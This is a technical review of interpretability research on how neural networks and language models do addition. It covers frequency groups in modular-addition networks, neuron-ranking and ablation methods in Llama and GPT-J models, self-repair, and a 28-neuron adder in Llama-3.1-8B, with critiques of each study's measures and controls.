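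An analyst who tested a frequency group in the Pizza network only on pairs of numbers far apart on that group's circle could wrongly conclude that the group does nothing. Other groups compensate for it on those pairs, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

Some networks may have no such frequency groups. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings by their strict criterion, and the share was between 6 and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Researchers therefore need to check a grouping by frequency, as Nanda and colleagues did, even on a task where circles are the standard explanation.

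### One neuron as one rectangle

Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the ReLU neurons get from one to the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for networks with constant attention, trained for $p = 59$. Each neuron reads its circle at some phase $\varphi$ and writes a wave with phase $2\varphi$. If a group had infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, its total output would be an integral:

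$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{\omega_k}{2}(a+b) + \varphi)\big]\cos(\omega_k c + 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$$

The right side is the score the algorithm needs. A real group of neurons approximates the area under the curve with rectangles, one per neuron. Each neuron's phase determines its rectangle's position, and its weights determine the width. In the main network, with 512 neurons and four frequencies, the approximation was off by only 3 to 5%.

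This account makes it hard to name individual neurons as responsible for the computation. With about 128 rectangles per frequency, removing one leaves a tiny gap. Removing every second neuron, in order of phase, would leave a coarser approximation of the same curve at half the height, so the network should still answer correctly. The removed half would have worked equally well, so neither half would be necessary.

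But the effect would depend heavily on which half of the neurons an analyst removed. For each pair, only the neurons on one side of the circle of phases are active. If all the neurons on that side are removed, the group adds nothing for that pair, while for other pairs it works as before. A random control therefore has to account for the phases of the removed neurons as well as their number.

Removing a single neuron also causes damage that has little to do with its function. ReLU is the sum of two parts, $x/2$ and $|x|/2$, and across a balanced group the $x/2$ parts cancel. He et al. demonstrated this by replacing ReLU in a trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$ or $x^2$ but fell to 4%, about the level of guessing, with $x$. Zeroing one neuron removes its useful $|x|/2$ part and also stops the $x/2$ parts of the other neurons from fully cancelling.

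Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks to see how general their account is. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, apart from neurons whose largest component was a constant. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons had mismatched frequencies. In 54 of the 100 fully matching networks, the phases met the researchers' criterion for being roughly evenly spread. The rectangles therefore describe many networks well, but not all.

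About 84% of neurons also had a smaller component at twice their main frequency. This component helps with pairs on opposite sides of the circle, where the main frequency gives a weak score. In the main network, the simpler Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the scores and the Pizza formula only 86%, although the $|x|/2$ part of the neurons followed the Pizza formula almost perfectly. A label such as "frequency 12 neuron" leaves out the second frequency's contribution, and a test that averages over all pairs could easily miss it.

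### Agreement on groups, disagreement on algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that Clock and Pizza networks differ in the way Zhong and colleagues proposed. They took one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and applied principal component analysis to the pre-activations of one frequency group in each. In both, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. They conclude that the original Clock, in which the MLP receives angles that have already been added, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

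The two papers measured different things. The disc describes the neurons' inputs, while Zhong and colleagues' main measure describes the final scores. It is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. It was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. Yip and colleagues' second frequencies show how a network that averages points can still produce scores that look like a Clock's, so the measure alone isn't enough to determine what the neurons do.

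The dispute also affects which component is thought to carry out step 2. Nanda and colleagues found two attention heads that multiply sines and cosines of the two inputs, so part of the angle addition seemed to happen before the MLP. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found that the input to each first-layer neuron is better described as one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, with no products. On that view, the neurons combine the two inputs. The frequency groups are the same in both accounts, and Feucht and colleagues found that addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also group by frequency.

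McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one general plan. Each group narrows the answer down to a set of candidates spaced regularly around the circle, and the groups together leave only one. This takes few frequencies. By their theorem, six frequencies picked at random for $p = 113$ have a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score, and thirteen are enough for $p$ = 1,000,000. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of $p$. If this number depends little on the width of the layer, wider layers will have larger groups rather than more of them. That could be one reason Kruthoff's lists of responsible neurons grew with the layer.

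Even so, the task does not fix the groups or their number. He and colleagues showed that a neuron's frequency depends on its random starting weights. All frequencies grow at first, and the one with the best combination of initial size and phase takes over. A list of neuron numbers from one training run therefore can't be reused for the next. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that changing the learning rule also alters how many frequencies a network depends on. The study ranked input frequencies by the size of the first-layer weights, kept or removed the top ones, and compared the result with 20 random sets of the same size. With a rule that equalises credit, the network still relied on its top-ranked frequencies but spread its dependence over more of them.

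## Ranking single neurons for arithmetic in language models

Nanda and colleagues could group neurons by frequency because their network only did modular addition. A pretrained language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and most of them matter little for arithmetic, so researchers usually start by ranking them. They change one neuron at a time, measure the effect on the answer, and keep the neurons with the largest effects.

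### Patching one neuron at a time

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, ranked neurons this way in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B has a single token for each number up to 1,000, so it must produce the whole answer at once, unlike Kruthoff's networks, which output separate digits.

The procedure has five steps:

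1. Find the layers that produce the answer. A linear classifier could read it accurately only at the last token position, from layer 16 onwards, so the search covers the MLPs of the last 16 layers at that position.
2. Take a problem that the model solves correctly, with answer $r$, and a random second problem with a different answer $r'$, for example 21 + 17.
3. Copy one neuron's activation from the second problem into the first and record how the probabilities of $r$ and $r'$ change.
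4. Average the effect over many problems and keep the 200 neurons with the highest average in each layer. This is about 1.5% of the layer, or 3,200 neurons in total for each operator.
5. Replace the activations of the other neurons in these layers with their averages over arithmetic problems, and check whether the model still works.

If $P$ is a probability before patching and $P^*$ the same probability afterwards, the effect in step 3 is

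$$E = \frac12\left[\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right] - 1$$

For example, suppose patching lowers the probability of the right answer, 158, from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002. Both fractions are then 2, and $E$ is 1.

For step 5, Nikankin and colleagues measure faithfulness. They divide the right answer's logit (its score before the conversion to probabilities) by the highest logit of any token, which gives 1 when the model is right. They then rescale this ratio so that the intact model scores 1 and the model with every component replaced by its average scores 0. A circuit of a few attention heads and all the MLPs averaged 0.96 over the four operators. Faithfulness was also high when they kept only the top 200 neurons per layer in the later MLPs.

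The random second problem makes the ranking less specific than it could be. Going from 226 − 68 to 21 + 17 changes the operands, the answer and the operator, so a neuron that only signals "subtraction" can get a high score. Pairs that differ in one respect, like those Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, would separate these roles.

Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, and therefore treat the operators as four separate circuits. The figure seems to come from comparing the lists of important neurons in pairs. On average, of all the neurons that appear on at least one of two lists, 54% appear on both and 46% on only one. Two lists of 3,200 neurons with this overlap share about 2,240, or 70% of each list, whereas random lists would share about 1.5%. The circuits for different operators therefore overlap more than "45% unique"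 suggests.

### Removing the neurons of one heuristic

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the top neurons' activations against the two operands and saw simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is most active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output weights promote numbers in that range. They call this kind of rule a heuristic. Other heuristics concern a number's remainder after division, a digit pattern, such as a 6 in the result's tens place, or two equal operands.

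They assigned neurons to heuristics automatically. For a heuristic that covers $k$ problems, the procedure finds the $k$ problems on which a neuron is most active, and assigns the neuron to the heuristic if the heuristic covers at least 60% of them. When the heuristic concerns the result, the procedure first multiplies each activation by how much the neuron's output weights promote the right answer. It gave 91% of the top neurons at least one label. The 60% threshold is strict for narrow heuristics and lenient for broad ones, since a neuron unrelated to whether the first operand is even would still overlap with that heuristic by about 50%.

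To test the labels, they zeroed all the neurons of one heuristic and measured accuracy on 100 problems that it covers and 100 that it doesn't. The averages over all heuristics were:

| Operator | Problems the heuristic covers | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Subtraction | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Multiplication | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Division | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Nikankin and colleagues report a 29% drop on covered problems, from an average accuracy of 95% before the ablation. The four averages in the table give a drop of about 25 percentage points on covered problems and 6 or 7 on the others, measured from the same 95%.

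Unlike Kruthoff's ablations, which had no control of equal size, this comparison zeroes the same neurons for both groups of problems, so the size of the set can't explain the difference. But a neuron gets its label because it is most active on the covered problems, and zeroing changes a neuron's output most where it is most active, so any set of neurons that supports the right answer when active should show a similar difference. The experiment is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the answer on the problems where they respond, but weaker evidence that the verbal rule describes them correctly.

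In a second experiment, they chose which neurons to remove separately for each problem, drawing from all the heuristics that apply to it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training checkpoints, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint they tested. Removing one heuristic at a time had left most answers correct, so the remaining heuristics can evidently compensate for the loss of one.

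### How the measure changes the ranking

A neuron's place in the ranking depends on how the researcher measures damage. Let $u$ be the rise in the logarithm of the contrasting answer's probability, and $v$ the fall in the logarithm of the right answer's. The formula for $E$ then becomes

$$E = \tfrac12\,(e^{u} + e^{v}) - 1$$

Because of the exponentials, a few problems with large changes can dominate the average. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.99 and the contrasting one 0.0067 on each of 100 problems. Patching neuron A gives $u = v = 0.3$ on every problem. Patching neuron B gives $u = v = 4$ on one problem and has no effect on the rest.

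| Measure | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Average $E$ | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Average fall in the right answer's log-probability | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Wrong answers after patching the neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answers after patching nine such neurons, if their effects on log-probability add | 100 | at most 9 |

B matters more by average $E$ and by accuracy, but A matters more by log-probability, and a group of neurons like A does much more damage than a group like B. Nikankin and colleagues checked one alternative measure, using logits instead of probabilities for whole heads and MLPs, and found that the most effective components stayed the same. Single neurons have smaller effects, so their order could be less stable.

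Faithfulness also differs from accuracy. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the model answers incorrectly, but the ratio is still 0.95. If the fully ablated model has a ratio of 0.6, faithfulness is 0.875.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, an older open model, adds two numbers below 100. Patching more than 440,000 neurons one by one would have taken too much compute, so they estimated each neuron's effect from gradients, a method known as attribution patching. When they kept the top 1% of neurons (4,587) and replaced the others with their averages, the model still solved 80% of the problems.

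When they varied how many neurons they kept, replacing some neurons raised the right answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy. They suggest that the replacement helps some problems much more than others. For example, it might raise the right answer's logit by 3 on half the problems and lower it by 1 on the other half. The average would rise by 1, but the model would now get the second half wrong if the right answer had led by less than 1 on those problems.

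The conflict may also come from how the measure is defined. Kantamneni and Tegmark's "logit difference" is the change in the right answer's logit alone, so an ablation that raises the logits of all numbers equally would count as an improvement without changing any answers. They could have avoided this by subtracting the average logit or the logit of the strongest wrong answer. They didn't investigate the conflict further and chose the number of neurons by accuracy.

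### Neurons for digit positions and carries

A researcher can also rank neurons by the information in their activations instead of their effect on the answer. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, did this for the units, tens and hundreds of three-digit sums. For each position, they grouped 1,000 sums by the pair of digits there, so that 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 are in the same group for the units. They then computed a Fisher score for every neuron:

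$$F = \frac{\text{variation of the activation between groups}}{\text{variation within groups}}$$

The digit pair accounts for a share $F/(1+F)$ of the activation's variance. The thresholds for Llama3-8B were 0.6 for the units, 0.5 for the tens and 0.9 for the hundreds, so the digit pair has to account for at least 38%, 33% and 47% of the variance. Random activations would score only about 0.06. On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers passed the threshold for at least one position, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues kept. Both numbers can be right because many neurons can vary with a digit and still have little effect on the answer.

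To test the sets, Baeumel and colleagues replaced the activations of one set with its activations from another sum. For example, if the activations of the units set come from 261 + 512 = 773, the model should answer 347 + 231 with 573 instead of 578. The table shows the results for addition in Llama3-8B when the two sums shared their first number.

| Set copied | Model switched to the expected answer | Rise in its probability | Fall in the original answer's probability |
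|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 31 points | 79 points |
| Tens | 33% | 23 points | 57 points |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 46 points | 77 points |

The three sets act as controls for one another, and each mostly changes its own digit. But the digits of the two answers can be combined in eight ways, and after the units set was copied, about 30% of the probability went to answers outside these eight. For the other two sets, the figure was 25% to 26%. The copying therefore also causes damage that the digit-by-digit account doesn't explain.

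All of these sums avoid carries. Baeumel and colleagues also copied the units set from a sum with a carry, 347 + 415 = 762, into 347 + 231. If these neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should change from 578 to 582. Instead, the probability rose most for 572, which has the new units digit and the old tens digit. They conclude that the model probably handles carries by a separate mechanism. This agrees with Kruthoff's finding that column addition and carrying can fail separately, but it doesn't identify any carry neurons in Llama3-8B. The selection couldn't have targeted them because it used only sums without carries.

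The results differed in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. When the model was about to write the hundreds digit, 70 to 90% of the MLP neurons varied with the hundreds digits. A large set also varied with the tens digits, but only in four layers, and none passed the threshold for the units. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the neurons that varied with the tens digits compute whether there is a carry into the hundreds. If so, models that split numbers into digits would be a better place to look for carry neurons.

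Language models make errors that look like failed carries. When GPT-J answers a sum with a wrong number, its answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Missing carries would make errors of −10 more common when the units digits add up to ten or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They traced the errors to the way the model converts its result into logits, which rise and fall with a period of 10 and so also favour answers that are off by 10. An analyst who only added ten back to the wrong answers, without separating sums that need a carry from those that don't, would have mistaken these errors for missing carries.

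### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

A ranking that finds neurons that do arithmetic should find many of the same ones when the problem is written differently. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested this in July 2026 on three Llama models, with each calculation written as symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. It used attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then measured their effects exactly with the same formula as Nikankin and colleagues.

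The first stage is meant to favour large and consistent effects, but it ranks neurons by their average effect plus one standard deviation, which rewards inconsistency. In the earlier example, neuron A has a standard deviation of 0 and stays at 0.35, while neuron B rises from 0.54 to about 5.9. With 2,000 candidates per layer, this may not have excluded many important neurons, but subtracting the standard deviation would have suited the purpose better.

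For addition in Llama-3-8B, the lists for all three formats shared 784 neurons. Each list had 200 neurons per layer, so the shared neurons made up about a quarter of each list. Three random lists of this size would be expected to share less than one neuron in total. The overlap, as a share of all the listed neurons, was highest for lists of 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell for longer ones.

The study then kept only the shared neurons and replaced everything else in the later MLPs with averages. Shared sets from lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought addition and subtraction close to full faithfulness, but multiplication and division needed more neurons. In a second test, removing only the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while removing random sets of the same size had little effect. Both results depend on the attention heads and earlier layers, which stayed intact.

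One experiment used problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of multiplications, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. The paper concludes that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from different activations within it.

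However, these neurons are in the layers that produce the answer, so copying their output from the successful run may just supply a finished answer. That would correct the failure even if it began much earlier, as it could have if attention heads brought the wrong operand to the last position. The result shows that the model can use the same neurons' output in either format, but not that these neurons caused the failure. Random neurons are also a weak control, and neurons that rank highly in only one format would be a stricter one.

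The shared neurons' heuristic labels were less stable across formats than the neurons themselves. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats. For addition, 53.9% did, far above the roughly 5% expected by chance. An exact match is a strict test because a neuron can have several labels. Still, a label from symbolic problems doesn't fully describe what a neuron responds to in code or text.

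### Effects that hide, offset or reinforce one another

Even a perfect measurement of single neurons can miss an important group. Let $E_i$ and $E_j$ be the effects of removing two neurons separately and $E_{ij}$ the effect of removing both. Their interaction is

$$I_{ij} = E_{ij} - E_i - E_j$$

For the OR gate in the first section, the interaction is 1 and the ranking misses both neurons. For the AND gate, the interaction is −1 because adding the single effects counts the same loss twice. Checking every pair among the 3,200 top neurons would take about 5.1 million measurements and would still miss backup neurons outside the list.

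Later layers can also make up for part of the loss from an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found late MLP layers that normally push down the most likely token. These effects appeared even in models trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They computed how much a head's output directly raises the logit of the correct next token, then replaced the output and measured how much the logit changed. If the direct contribution is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3, or 60% of the direct contribution. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models. It was usually incomplete and varied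 greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

They attribute part of this, possibly 30%, to the final normalisation step. This step divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and all logits grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

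Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 directly, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% increase in scale offsets more than half of the loss. The scale is the same for every token and can't change which answer comes first, so this kind of self-repair distorts rankings by logit but not rankings by accuracy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the compensating units always oppose the neuron, rather than switching on after it is ablated, and removing the neuron removes the opposition. Rushing and Nanda had considered self-repair too noisy to have a single explanation.

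Their evidence comes from four language models that judge statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron accounts for 52.7% of the model's preference for the correct verdict: replacing its activation with that from the opposite statement lowers the preference from 7.78 to 3.67. Ahmad and colleagues changed the activation of such neurons in steps, with $\lambda = 1$ for its normal value, 0 for the midpoint between the true and false versions, and −1 for the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict. For 68 of 81 units, the contribution followed a sloping straight line:

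$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Of these 68, 52 had a negative slope. For example, a unit with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes −0.5 in the intact model and 0.5 at the midpoint. The unit follows the same rule throughout, although an analyst who looked only at the ablated model would think that it had begun to compensate for the ablation. The lines also predicted contributions at steps that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

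Ahmad and colleagues found that the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. Some of the difference may come from using different measures. Ahmad and colleagues used the gap between the logits of true and false words, and a change of scale usually alters that gap less than it alters one large logit.

Two of their results also apply to groups of neurons. In the three models where two neurons carried most of the verdict, changing both affected the later units more than changing either one alone. For small changes, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, because each neuron could still supply part of the signal when the other was disturbed. The units that responded most tended to have input weights that aligned with the main neuron's output weights, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over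 all four models. For arithmetic, this suggests a practical way to find neurons to test together without trying every pair.

None of these measurements of self-repair used arithmetic, so we can't say how much self-repair changes the rankings of arithmetic neurons. In Kruthoff's networks, nothing after the final MLP can compensate for a removed neuron except the normalisation. In Llama3-8B, many layers after layer 17 could compensate for a neuron removed there, so removing it measures its net effect on the answer, which can be much smaller than its direct contribution. The group removals give some reassurance, because removing the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness in all three formats, which means the remaining neurons couldn't replace them.

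### An algorithm or a collection of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, without a general algorithm. For 226 − 68, one neuron might boost results from 150 to 180, another results ending in 8, and another results with 5 in the tens place, and only 158 satisfies all three. They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that the neurons of the final model already explained, on average, 79% of the heuristics' contribution at earlier checkpoints. On their project page, they infer from the ablations during training that a separate, algorithm-based mechanism is unlikely.

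Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models do use an algorithm, a version of the Clock. They found that GPT-J represents a number by its position on a line, which tracks its size, and on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Early MLPs in the circuit combine the positions of the two operands into the position of the sum, and later MLPs convert the result into an answer. To test this, they replaced the top neurons' pre-activations with fitted waves of these four periods plus linear terms. The model kept about 75% of its performance with the real values.

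But they couldn't isolate the algorithm's central step, which combines the two operands. Their fit also has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, enough to approximate many patterns that aren't part of a Clock. They found weaker evidence for the Clock in Llama3.1-8B and expect that model to use modified algorithms. The two papers' main results come from different models, although Nikankin and colleagues report similar heuristics in GPT-J.

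Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even results follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to results ending in 8 has a pattern with period 10. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 looks like part of a slower wave. In the 2026 study of formats, about 60% of the heuristic labels on the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B were remainders or digit patterns of the result, most of which repeat at regular intervals.

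Baeumel and colleagues describe heuristics in a third way, as fragments of digit-by-digit addition. They found a neuron for even results in their units set and one for results from 900 to 999 in their hundreds set. This comparison was informal and covered only the highest-scoring neurons.

Removing neurons shows that the answer depends on them, but it can't show whether they implement a collection of rules or an algorithm spread over many neurons, since both would fail when enough neurons are missing. In the modular addition networks in the last section, for example, each neuron contributes one small piece of a known algorithm. The knockouts therefore aren't enough to support the claim that no algorithm exists.

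A better comparison would replace the neurons' activations with what each description predicts. Kantamneni and Tegmark have done this for descriptions that use waves. For heuristics, one could give each neuron one fixed activation when a problem fits its rule and another when it doesn't, then measure accuracy on problems that weren't used to choose the rules. One could also test the heuristics against the model's errors. If gaps in the rules cause mistakes, the model should fail where few heuristics apply. Nikankin and colleagues checked this on 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found more applicable heuristic neurons for the incorrect ones. Those neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower, so the heuristics don't yet explain well which problems the model gets wrong.

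## Twenty-eight addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

The rankings in the last section measure each neuron's effect on the answer. Feucht and colleagues instead first used interventions to find where in the residual stream Llama-3.1-8B holds a sum, and then used the output weights to find the neurons that write there. They found 28 neurons in one layer, which they tested by removing them and, separately, by removing everything else in the layer.

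One question was "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 using the same neurons as for ordinary sums, then converts the result, 14, into February. It does not move six places around a circle from August, even though language models represent the months on a circle.

### Directions that hold the sum

The first step uses distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS looks for a few directions whose contents, when copied from one prompt into another, change the answer as predicted.

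Copying single neurons can miss such directions, as a small example from the same paper makes clear. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output a positive number only if both are 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

If we try to switch on the first input of (0, 1) by copying $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1), the output should become positive, but it stays negative at −0.26. The two hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20°. Rotating them back gives one direction for each input, and copying along the first direction gives an output of 0.08.

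In a language model, nobody knows the right directions in advance, so DAS learns them by gradient descent. Let $x_o$ be the residual stream on the original prompt and $x_c$ the residual stream on a contrasting one. The matrix $R$ has $k$ columns of length one, all at right angles to each other. The patched residual stream is

$$x = x_o + R\,R^{\top}(x_c - x_o)$$

This replaces the $k$ coordinates along the columns of $R$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the original prompt is 20 + 31 and the contrasting one is 6 + 8, the model should answer 14. Training adjusts $R$ to make that answer more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed.

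Feucht and colleagues trained $R$ on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others, all drawn from problems the model solves correctly. For addition, copying 16 directions at the end of layer 18 produced the predicted answer in 96.6% of the test pairs.

They identified the layer by running the search before and after each attention block and MLP. Just before the MLP of layer 18, they could swap the starting month separately from the number of months to add, with 93% success. Just after this MLP, this swap succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but they could swap the resulting month. This is good evidence that the MLP combines the two inputs. The evidence is weaker for ordinary sums, where swapping one of the two numbers worked only 62 to 64% of the time even before the MLP.

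A successful swap doesn't prove that the directions hold the quantity the researcher has in mind. Geiger and colleagues found directions in one language model that seemed to represent a relation between two words but actually held the two words. Similarly, the 16 directions could hold both numbers, with later layers adding them. The month results are evidence against this, since the starting month is no longer available separately once the MLP has run.

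### Scoring neurons by what they write

The second step uses the weights. For each neuron in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues computed how much of its output weight vector $w_i$ lies in the subspace that DAS found:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} w_i \rVert}{\lVert w_i \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the neuron writes only to the subspace and 0 if it writes only at right angles to the subspace. For addition, 28 neurons scored above 0.4, the threshold for keeping a neuron. Because the score is a ratio of lengths, a neuron at the threshold has only 16% of the squared length of its output vector in the subspace.

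That is still far more than chance would give. On average, a random vector in $d$ dimensions has a share $k/d$ of its squared length in a $k$-dimensional subspace. Here $k = 16$ and $d = 4{,}096$, so a random vector would score about $\sqrt{16/4096} \approx 0.06$. The highest score among 14,336 random vectors, one for each neuron in the layer, would be only about 0.11.

Random vectors are a weak baseline, though. DAS began its search among the directions in which the residual stream varies most, and neurons may write to those directions for many reasons unrelated to numbers. The scores for a subspace trained to hold something unrelated would be a stricter baseline.

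Unlike the SVD coordinates described earlier, $\omega_i$ doesn't change when a neuron is rescaled, because the constant cancels, or when the axes are rotated within the subspace. But the score ignores how strongly a neuron writes. A neuron that is almost never active can score 1 and still make no difference to the answer, so the list needs to be tested by ablation.

The threshold is a weak point. Feucht and colleagues chose it by eye from the distribution of addition scores and then applied it to the other tasks, which gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one hours neuron are among the 28. The shorter lists may partly result from the method, since the subspaces for months and weekdays had only eight dimensions, and smaller subspaces tend to give lower scores. Adding neurons back in order of score and plotting the accuracy would have been a better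 way to choose the cutoff.

### Removing the neurons and removing the rest

The ablations set activations in layer 18 to zero. The table shows accuracy on ordinary sums of numbers up to 100, and on the other tasks when the number added is at most one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
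| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The two ablations act as controls for each other. Zeroing the 28 neurons lowers addition accuracy by 70.5 percentage points, while zeroing the other 14,308 lowers it by 8.2. A random set of 28 would come almost entirely from those others, so it would be very unlikely to lower accuracy as much. This is much stronger evidence than Kruthoff's lists, because those covered half to three-quarters of the layer.

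On the other three tasks, about half of the correct answers stay correct without the 28 neurons. Either other neurons in the layer or other layers can do part of the computation. Zeroing the whole MLP would help distinguish these possibilities, but the ablation tables don't include that ablation.

Feucht and colleagues also reversed the sign of the 28 activations, which lowered accuracy on addition to 3%. Activations in a gated MLP can be negative, and these neurons' activations alternate between positive and negative as the sum changes. Zero is therefore a fairly neutral value for many of them, while reversing the sign supports wrong answers.

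The neurons mattered for other wordings too, but less consistently. For one rephrased weekday question, removing them lowered accuracy from 95% to 50%, while keeping only them gave 98%. For a question about the time of a flight, removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy from 39% to 23%, but keeping only them lowered it further, to 20%. The set is therefore not sufficient for the flight question, and other neurons in the layer must contribute something that the standard wording doesn't need.

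### Six periods and two parity neurons

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all problems with the same sum, and found that this average rose and fell with one of these periods as the sum increased. They separately trained linear probes to read the sine and cosine of the sum from the residual stream, for every period up to 150. Each neuron's output weights lined up best with the probes for the same period as its activations. They had used the write score to select the neurons, without reference to any period, so this match is a real check on the groups, like the one Nanda and colleagues made for modular addition.

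Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, works through 6 + 8. On the circle with period 2, the sum is 0 + 0 = 0. With period 5 it is 1 + 3 = 4, and with period 10 it is 6 + 8 = 14, which is equivalent to 4. These three circles determine only the last digit of the answer, so the model needs the longer periods to distinguish 14 from 4 or 24.

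None of this involves a separate carry. For 17 + 25, the circle with period 10 gives 2 and the circle with period 100 gives 42, which already includes the carried one. The 28 neurons are therefore addition neurons, not carry neurons in Kruthoff's sense.

In principle, the circle with period 100 could identify every number below 100 by itself. But 41 and 42 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would lead to the wrong answer. On the circle with period 2, they are 180° apart. Goodfire suggests that the short periods separate neighbouring numbers like these, but describes the question as open.

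The two neurons with period 2 allow a direct test of this idea. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, the other when two even numbers give an even sum. Their output weights point in almost the same direction within the subspace (cosine similarity 0.997), but the second neuron's activation is always negative, so it writes in the opposite direction. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only these two neurons on the months task, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This is the study's most specific ablation because the neurons' label predicts which mistakes should appear, just as a missing carry predicts answers that are one too low.

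The list of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. When only these neurons were kept, most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that neurons with longer periods fell below their threshold. All six periods also divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Sums in the addition task go up to 200, so the model must get the hundreds digit from something other than these six circles.

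### One adder for several tasks

The shared neurons suggest that the model reuses its adder, and swapping activations between tasks tests this more directly. Feucht and colleagues copied the directions for the answer from a months question into an addition prompt. If the model had computed 6 + 8 on the way to February, the addition prompt should now produce 14. More than 60% of the swaps gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model never answered with a month. The extra 100 fits the point about the periods, though the paper's explanation is that months questions never require a hundreds digit.

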